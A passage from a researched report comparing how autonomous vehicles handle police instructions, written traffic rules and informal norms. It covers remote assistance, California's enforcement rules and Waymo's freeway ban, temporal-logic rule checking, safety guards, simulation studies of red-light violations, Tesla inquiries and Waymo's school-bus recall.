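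This help makes it hard to tell what the driving policy has learned. Suppose an officer waves a robotaxi around a fire engine and the car goes the right way. The policy may have responded correctly to the wave, or an assistant may have looked at the camera images and approved the route. A crash report that lists the automated system as engaged doesn't rule out an assistant's involvement, since assistants can advise a car while its software keeps driving.

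Human help can also make it harder to tell why a car failed. If a car sits in front of a fire station for two minutes, its software may have misread the scene, or it may have asked for help promptly and waited for an answer. Better training would address the first problem, while more staff or a faster connection might solve the second. Waymo's delays during the San Francisco power outage came partly from waiting for help.

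If the car responds in time, it matters little for public safety whether a person or the software understood the officer, but judging whether the policy has learned to obey requires knowing which one did. Companies could make this clearer by publishing how often remote assistants step in, but all seven that Senator Markey's office asked refused to say. Markey doesn't consider remote assistance unsafe in itself and says it may be an important backup.

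Tandon and colleagues note that first responders make decisions within seconds, and that having to contact remote staff delays them and gives them another task. In Phoenix, an officer at a crash scene had to stop and call Waymo. A car is much less of a burden on responders if it requests remote help before it enters the scene than if an officer has to make the call.

### California's rules and the freeway order

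Until recently, police in California could do little about a driverless car that broke a traffic law in front of them. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Can driverless cars get tickets?" reports that officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write a ticket because the car had no driver, so they contacted the company.

California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). From 1 July, police could give companies a "notice of noncompliance" when their driverless cars broke traffic laws, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. The notices come from a state law, Assembly Bill 1777. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed ordinary traffic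 tickets, but legislators weakened it. Arizona and Texas let officers cite the vehicle's registered owner.

These notices could become a much better source of evidence than viral videos, because an officer who records that a car ignored a hand signal was there and knows what the signal meant. They still won't cover encounters in which nobody has time to write one, and an officer may not know whether a remote assistant was involved.

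The rules also require companies to answer officials within 30 seconds and to act within two minutes on an order to clear an area, according to *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026). The order uses a geofence, a digital boundary on the map. Under the California DMV's published text, an emergency official specifies how long the restriction lasts, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for that time.

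A geofence avoids several of the failures described above. The car doesn't need to recognise tape or read a gesture, and it can't lose sight of a boundary stored in its map. Because somebody has to send the order first, a geofence may work well at a large fire that lasts for hours, but it won't help a car in the first seconds after a crash, or at a traffic break that begins just ahead of it. A fleet that relies on geofences may obey more reliably even if its driving policy has learned nothing new.

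California's strongest response to the freeway incidents was an 11 November order barring Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. The Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. It cited the traffic break on Interstate 280 and an incident in which three robotaxis entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. It noted that both happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May.

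The order has no fixed end date. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before the department decides whether they can return to freeways. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states, the second such pause since the service began in 2025. Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel.

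The order was apparently still in force on 30 November, when Rivers wrote that Waymo was keeping its robotaxis off highways until it was confident about how they would handle closed lanes.

### Tesla, Zoox and Baidu

Almost all of the detailed public records concern Waymo, which has by far the largest driverless service in the United States. A company with fewer driverless cars will have fewer encounters with police, and fewer people will film them, so the records don't show that Waymo's competitors obey officers better.

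Tesla and Zoox were among the seven companies that refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often remote staff intervene. The Los Angeles Times also reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin, but it does not connect the investigation with police or closed roads. If the person supervising a Tesla brakes when an officer raises a hand, there may be no public record of what the software would have done.

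Baidu, a Chinese technology company, runs its robotaxis mainly in China, where US rules on recall filings and crash reports don't apply. Without comparable records, there is no sound basis for comparing how well Baidu's and Waymo's cars obey traffic police.

### Encounters that leave no record

A robotaxi that stops for an officer, waits and goes when told to will rarely appear in these records. The Los Angeles car appears only because an SUV hit it. Records of failure are also incomplete, because a car that moves off too early onto an empty road may go unreported.

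Even a rough estimate depends heavily on how often the cars meet officers. If one Waymo trip in 10,000 passed an officer directing traffic, half a million trips a week would include 50 such encounters, or about 1,300 between the crash on 8 May and the end of the update on 6 November. At one trip in 100,000, there would have been about 130 encounters, and one crash would be a much worse result.

Mileage can't replace this count, because a car may meet no officers in a thousand miles on quiet streets at night and a dozen in a few miles around a stadium. The California State Assembly has published a figure of 61.5 million miles for Waymo's driving from 2023 onwards, but that total doesn't show how often the cars met officers.

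It is also unclear how human drivers would compare. They too enter closed lanes, block ambulances and misread officers, and NHTSA's letter notes that people who impede emergency crews can face fines or jail. But a human driver who ignores an officer does not prompt a recall. The video of the Waymo at the traffic break drew more than 3.3 million views, while a person who did the same might have received only a ticket.

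Researchers could compare robotaxis and human drivers fairly at places where police regularly direct traffic, such as the junctions around a stadium after a match. They could film both responding to the same officers and count how many stop when signalled, stay stopped when another vehicle hides the officer, and go when released. Waymo would need to disclose which cars received remote help.

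## Comparison: how well the same kinds of system follow written rules

Written rules are in some ways easier for automated driving systems to follow than social norms, because engineers can state many of them precisely, check whether a car broke them and forbid it to do so. Even so, research models run many red lights in simulation, and Waymo's commercial robotaxis have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses.

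### What makes a rule easier to engineer

The written rule for a red light requires a driver to stop when the signal for their lane is red, whatever other drivers would like. Anyone with a recording of the light and the car can check whether the driver complied. The exceptions are few and mostly written down, so engineers can make the rule a hard constraint that the planner may not trade against speed or comfort.

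Letting one car in at a merge differs from following a written rule because when to do it depends on how slowly traffic is moving, whether the other driver wants the gap and whether somebody has just let a car in. Reasonable people could watch the same recording and disagree about whether a driver was rude, so an engineer who wanted to forbid rudeness would first have to settle that disagreement.

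### A red light in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how things change over time. It lets engineers write a traffic rule in a form that a program can check. Let *red* mean that the light for the car's lane is red, and *behind* mean that the front of the car is behind the stop line. One version of the rule is then

□ ((red ∧ behind) → ○ (behind ∨ ¬red))

Here □ means "at every moment", ○ "at the next moment", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", ¬ "not" and → "if … then". In words, whenever the light is red and the car is behind the line, the car must still be behind the line at the next moment unless the light has changed.

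A checker applies the formula to a record of the drive. In this made-up record, it finds a violation in the last row:

| Time | Light | Front of the car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 seconds | Yellow | Behind the line | Rule not yet triggered |
| 5.0 seconds | Red | Behind the line | Car must stay behind the line |
| 5.1 seconds | Red | Over the line | Violation |

If the car had crossed at 4.9 seconds, the rule would not have applied and the car could have cleared the junction. The checker can also measure a margin, which is 1.2 for a car that stops 1.2 metres short of the line and −0.5 for one that ends up half a metre over it. During training, the margin is more useful than a pass or fail because it distinguishes a car that narrowly overran the line from one that never braked.

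Even a rule this simple has more than one precise version. Sisask and colleagues, whose self-play policy ignored stop lines at junctions without lights, inspected 110 of its red-light violations in the CARLA simulator. In about 84% of them, the light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line. Their training simulator penalised a car for touching a red stop line, whereas CARLA penalised any car that had not fully entered the junction when the light changed. Under the formula above, most of these cases would not count as violations. The researchers suspect that the mismatch caused the violations. If so, the policy had learned a slightly different rule from the one in the test.

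An officer's authority needs only a few more symbols. Let *waved* mean that an officer is directing this car to go:

□ ((red ∧ behind ∧ ¬waved) → ○ (behind ∨ ¬red ∨ waved))

An order to stop also has to last. With W for "until, or forever if that never happens", the rule is

□ (ordered to stop → (behind W released))

Under this formula, the car stays behind the line after the officer's arms drop or a lorry hides the officer. The difficulty with officers is therefore in deciding from camera images when *waved* and *released* are true, rather than in the logic. A car has the same problem with *red*, but a traffic light is easier to recognise because it has a fixed position and only a few states.

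Engineers could write a formula for the merge too, with a term that records whether the car has already let someone in. But they would have to invent the list of exceptions, and drivers in another city might not accept it.

### How a guard replaces an unsafe command

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard placed between a trained network and the car's controls. The guard is meant to prevent rule violations, whereas a checker that runs after the drive can only report them. The network was TFv6, a research model that learned by imitation to drive in CARLA. The guard leaves the network unchanged and adds no learned parts.

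At each time step, the guard reads the network's own detections of objects, road layout and signals. Five hand-written rules turn these into limits on the controls. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering at speed. If the network's command is within every limit, the guard passes it on. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest command that meets every limit.

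The red-light rule starts with the highest speed from which the car could still stop in time:

safe speed = √(2 × braking rate × distance to the line)

limit on throttle = (safe speed − current speed) ÷ scaling speed

The limit runs from 1 (full throttle) to −1 (full brake). In practice the guard measures the distance with a safety buffer.

Suppose, for illustration, a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, with a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared and a scaling speed of 5 metres per second. At 18 metres from the line, the safe speed is 12 metres per second and the limit is 0.4, so the guard allows a command of 0.3, which is gentle acceleration. At 12.5 metres, the limit reaches zero and the guard stops the car from accelerating. If the car were still doing 10 metres per second at 8 metres, the safe speed would be 8 metres per second and the limit −0.4. The network might still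 output 0.3, but the guard would replace it with −0.4, braking the car without changing the steering.

The guard also scales the limit by the network's confidence that the light is red, so a doubtful detection produces gentler braking. This avoids sudden stops for lights that aren't there, but it also weakens the constraint when the network detects a real red light with low confidence.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on 100 pairs of short simulated routes. Both routes in a pair presented the same hazard, once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones. With the guard, the car completed 81.3% of the unfamiliar routes cleanly, up from 70.7%, and collided with a pedestrian on 3.0%, down from 6.3%. On the familiar routes, clean completions fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%. The main drawback was that the car drove too slowly on more routes, 92.0% compared with 72.3%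 without the guard.

The scores without the guard came from a public leaderboard, while the scores with it came from the researchers' own runs, so small differences in set-up may have contributed to the gains. The gains are also mostly in avoided collisions, so they are weak evidence that the red-light rule in particular worked.

This kind of guard suits prohibitions. It can hold a car at a red light or behind a school bus, but because it can only slow or stop the car, it can't make a hesitant one take its turn at a four-way stop. When limits conflict, the guard applies the most restrictive one, so it would hold the car at a red light even if an officer waved it through. Engineers could add an exception for officers, but its safety would depend on how well the software could tell an officer from a passer-by.

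### Written standards that depend on custom

Some written standards don't specify a condition that can be checked to tell when they apply. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, uses the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers as a benchmark for self-driving vehicles. To apply that phrase to a particular manoeuvre, somebody has to decide what a careful driver would have done, which depends partly on informal norms, such as how much room drivers normally leave a cyclist.

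US regulators use similar language. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing what Waymo described as minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised "appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time and young pedestrians were nearby. The agency also expects to examine whether Waymo's cars obey posted speed limits around schools.

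A program can check from the car's own records whether it obeyed the speed limit, but it can check for appropriate caution only after someone decides how much slower than the limit a careful driver would go past a group of children. A car could obey every numerical limit and still not be cautious enough. A developer who wanted to train a car to show appropriate caution would need the kind of human judgements that researchers collect about courtesy.

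### Research models at red lights

Learned policies can also find precise rules hard to follow. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how often five published research models and one of their own ran red lights in Odyssey, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs 100 urban routes from real recordings and renders what the car's cameras would see. The best published model, garage, ran 18 of the 57 red lights it met (32%), and the worst, AutoVLA, ran 32 of 54 (59%). The researchers' own model ran 27 of 64 (42%).

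These results are very poor for such a basic rule, but they come from one run per model. If each light counts as an independent trial, the 95% confidence intervals are about 21–44% for garage and 46–71% for AutoVLA. Lights on the same route are not independent, so the true uncertainty is greater. The simulator also left part of some models' camera views black, which could have hidden some lights.

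The models also had trouble with ordinary driving. When they had to change lanes before a junction, they did so cleanly less than half the time, from 2 of 32 cases for one model to 7 of 19 for garage. AutoVLA failed on a third of straight stretches of road. The models may therefore run red lights more because they drive poorly in general than because they have particular trouble with rules.

Four of the published models had done much better on NAVSIM, a test that scores a four-second plan starting from a moment in a recorded human drive. On turns, 86–95% of their plans passed a set of checks that included traffic lights. But a plan can begin after the human driver has already slowed for a light, which makes the light easier to obey than in a closed-loop test, where the model has to slow the car itself.

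### Reading the light and stopping for it

As in the gesture tests, a model can identify a traffic light correctly and still respond wrongly. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) describes a driving model given extra training to represent the state of the light and the distance to the stop line. The model identified the light's colour correctly 93.7% of the time, but the share of cases in which its planned path overshot the line on red fell only from 7.3% to 6.8%. Unnecessary stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%.

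The training did reduce the error in the model's speed at the stop line by about 13%. But this was an open-loop test, which compares the model's plans with recordings without letting it drive, so it can't show how often the car would have run a light.

Written reasoning doesn't guarantee a response either. Alpamayo 1.5, another model that Gao and colleagues tested, writes a sentence about the scene before each plan. Near turns, the plan kept the car's current speed whether the sentence called for going or for stopping, yielding or following. Developers who read only these sentences would be misled about how the car was going to behave.

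A direct penalty works better. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that penalising a policy for running red lights cut its violation rate from 3.88% to 2.03%, counting only scenes in which the recorded human had obeyed the light. The policy received the light's state as data and didn't have to detect it in images. These rates aren't directly comparable with the share of lights that models ran on Odyssey, but they are much lower, which suggests that detecting the light accounts for some of the difficulty.

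The same penalty lowered all six of the policy's overall scores on the nuPlan benchmark. The benchmark doesn't score red-light violations, so the policy lost points for driving more lawfully. A car can also run a red light and still pass on Gao and colleagues' score for turns, because they designed it to measure turning. Researchers who train only for such scores have little incentive to reduce traffic-light violations, even though these are easy to count.

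Hand-written planners can do better than learned ones. Gao and colleagues cite NavSafe-∞, a benchmark of 28 kinds of dangerous event, in which a rule-based planner succeeded in 81% of cases and the best of 20 learned policies in 62%. The rule-based PDM-Lite cleanly completed 95.3% of the routes with unfamiliar objects that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues used. But PDM-Lite reads the exact state of the simulator instead of interpreting sensor data. Explicit rules can therefore work very well when the facts they refer to are available, which they often aren't for a car on a real road.

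### Work zones in Safe2Drive

Roadworks replace lane markings with barrels, cones and temporary routes, so a driver has to work out which written rules still apply. In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios in CARLA, 75 of them in work zones modelled on a state transport authority's guidelines. They tested two public research models without retraining them. LEAD, a version of TFv6, uses cameras, lidar and radar, while SimLingo uses only cameras.

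| Result | LEAD | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the standard Bench2Drive test | 82.1% | 67.3% |
| Success on 75 work-zone routes | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Work-zone routes with a collision | 36.0% | 45.3% |
| Routes with a red-light violation, all 100 scenarios | 3 | 6 |

Both models succeeded much less often in the work zones than on the standard test, even though they had trained in those simulated towns. LEAD did better than SimLingo on the standard test but completed fewer work-zone routes. Skill on ordinary roads evidently transferred badly to roads with temporary layouts. Waymo's two recalls over closed freeway lanes show that commercial systems can have related problems, though its cars use different software and encountered real cones at freeway speeds.

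Sahu and colleagues counted routes with a violation, not the share of lights that the cars ran, so their red-light counts aren't directly comparable with those from Odyssey, which look far worse. A car that crashes or gets stuck before it reaches a light can't run it, and LEAD got stuck on about a third of all routes.

Seven of the nine routes with a red-light violation were in clear daylight. Sahu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can see the signal but don't decide correctly what it requires. That fits the findings from *RedLight-VLA*, but nine routes are too few to establish a pattern, even with both models' runs combined. LEAD also got stuck most often in fog, which may have kept it from reaching some lights there.

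Safe2Drive does not yet test whether systems stop for school buses, the rule that has caused Waymo the most trouble. The researchers plan to add scenarios with school buses and emergency vehicles.

### NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla

Tesla's supervised system also breaks written rules. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2.88 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving, according to a Xinhua report reposted by Sina Auto, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and changing lanes against the direction of traffic. Fourteen involved crashes, which injured 23 people.

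In six of the crashes, a Tesla using the system entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that the software misread the signal or failed to stop completely, and that Tesla neither fixed nor acknowledged the problem. NHTSA also said it would look at how the system behaves at railway crossings.

These reports show that a widely sold learned system sometimes enters junctions on red. They don't show how often, because nobody has published how many red lights the cars encountered. The reports probably miss errors that supervising drivers corrected in time, and they may include cases where the driver pressed the accelerator.

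The inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, which could lead to a recall if NHTSA finds an unreasonable safety risk. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding since then. A separate investigation has gone further, but its progress is not evidence about red lights. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, it concerns glare, fog and dust, and covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

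In October 2026, NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*. The agency put the number of vehicles at about 1,000. The petition is only an allegation, but it should be fairly easy to check with little more than the car's speed, its position and the hours when the lower limit applied.

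### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* notes. This rule looks almost ideal to an engineer because the signals are large and bright, and the duty to wait ends when the bus driver switches off the lights and retracts the arm.

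Waymo nevertheless recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains how the fault arose. Waymo's system had long included features to keep its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions.

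After that, an encounter could go wrong as follows:

1. The car slowed or stopped for a school bus with its signals on.
2. The new prediction method led the system to conclude that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The system gave getting out of the way priority over waiting.
4. The car drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

In these cases, the car responded to the bus correctly at first, but then made the mistake of putting courtesy ahead of a legal duty, as a planner with a large courtesy weight may do. The courtesy didn't help anyone, because a bus that has stopped to let children off does not need the car to move.

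The August release also shows that a car can lose an ability it had. The features for priority vehicles had caused no known problem of this kind before, and a change in a different part of the system exposed this one. A developer who has checked that one version follows a rule can't assume that later versions will.

The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company reported no collisions from the fault.

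With the fix, the system no longer puts moving out of the way ahead of staying stopped for the bus. In the notation used earlier, it should satisfy

□ (stopped for the bus → (stationary W signals off))

A developer could run this check on every recorded encounter with a school bus before releasing new software. It could also enforce the rule with a guard. Either measure would probably have caught the fault Waymo describes, as long as the software kept recognising the signals. Waymo doesn't explain in its report why its existing tests and onboard checking layer missed the fault.

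### Why the school-bus counts differ

Published counts of these incidents vary because the people counting included different things:

| Who counted | Period | Number | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 | Citations it linked to the software fault |
| Austin Independent School District | Start of the 2025–26 school year to 19 November 2025 | 19 | Illegal passes of its buses |
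| Austin Independent School District | Start of the 2025–26 school year to 5 December 2025 | 20 | The same, with one more case |
| Atlanta Public Schools | May to 11 November 2025 | 6 | Passes of buses with the stop arm out |

The two districts had therefore reported 26 cases by 5 December. Waymo's 12 citations probably overlap with these, so adding the two figures would count some cases twice. Even if all 12 came from Austin and Atlanta, 14 of the 26 cases would not be among them.

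The software fault can't explain all of those cases. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, Atlanta's cases began in May, three months before Waymo produced the faulty release. Atlanta police sent the company a $1,000 notice for each of the six cases, so a lack of penalties doesn't explain the gap there. Elsewhere, some cases may have had the same cause without leading to a citation, as happened on 22 September.

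Some cars also behaved differently from the recall's description. In at least three of the Atlanta videos, a Waymo crossed a double yellow line to get round the bus. The case that prompted the federal investigation involved a car coming from a side street. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the car passing in front of the bus near students who were getting off, then turning left around it and continuing down the road. The car may not have had a clear view of the stop arm, which was on the other side of the bus. That would be a failure to recognise the situation, which would need a different fix.

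According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the Austin district listed at least five violations after Waymo told it that a fix was out. Because the update took 12 days to reach every car, some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software. The district told CBS News that the 20th citation also came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

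### Violations after the fix

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the problem it was meant to fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA said most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the update. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that the agency closed its original investigation the same week.

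Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If both statements are right, any cited violations after the fix happened by March, and the cars may have improved since then. But a car can pass a school bus illegally without getting a citation, because somebody has to record the violation and pursue it. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses are on the road.

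The fix may have cured the fault it targeted while other faults remained, so the number of later incidents doesn't by itself show that it failed. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that NHTSA also wants to identify what caused those incidents. Remote staff may have played a part, since the agency had already asked Waymo how its remote staff and software decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus.

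The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining an incident on 12 January 2026 and similar cases involving Austin's school buses. It intends to issue safety recommendations.

In December 2025 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the update had brought performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", as quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). This could be true, as human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do so before it decided on the recall, but the recall report includes no rate for either people or robotaxis.

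To test the claim, researchers would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars had encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked for that number for each vehicle. These encounters should be easier to count than those with police officers or merging drivers, because a school bus with its signals on is distinctive.

### The three kinds of requirement side by side

| | Written rule | Informal norm | Authority instruction |
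|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Stopping at a red light | Letting one car in at a merge | Stopping for an officer's raised arm |
| Trigger | A sign, signal or marking, usually in a fixed place | Other people's positions, timing and small movements | A gesture, police manoeuvre or cordon, often in an unexpected place |
| Exceptions | Mostly written down | Unwritten, and different from place to place | Few, such as for a driver too close to stop safely |
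| Training data | Plentiful for traffic lights, scarcer for roadworks | Plentiful but unlabelled, with rude driving mixed in | Scarce, and often without the gesture |
| Test | Compare the car's path with the state of the signal | Ask people, and measure how much they brake or hesitate | Vary the gesture and the traffic light separately |
| Typical failure | Detecting the signal but driving on | Giving way too late or too ambiguously to help | Moving off before the officer releases the car |

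Written rules and officers' orders overlap. A written rule requires cars to stop for a school bus, but the requirement resembles an officer's order because the bus driver turns it on and a car has to keep waiting until the driver turns it off. However, the school-bus fault didn't depend on losing sight of the bus, unlike the failure at the officer-controlled intersection that led to Waymo's November 2026 recall.

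When a driving system makes a mistake, the fault is easier to find and correct if it breaks a written rule. Waymo could find the school-bus fault by looking for cars that moved while a stop arm was out, and it could state exactly what the new software should do instead. Searching a fleet's recordings for every time another driver felt that a robotaxi had pushed in would be much harder.

It is still unclear whether learned policies follow written rules more reliably than the other two kinds of requirement, because no published study appears to have tested one policy on all three. The red-light figures come from research models in simulation, the school-bus cases from a commercial fleet with an unknown number of encounters, and much of the evidence on courtesy from small experiments. A fairer comparison would test one policy on equal numbers of red lights, merges and officer-controlled junctions,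 with equally visible cues. It would also test a version of the policy that receives the correct cue as data, to separate failures to recognise a requirement from failures to act on it.
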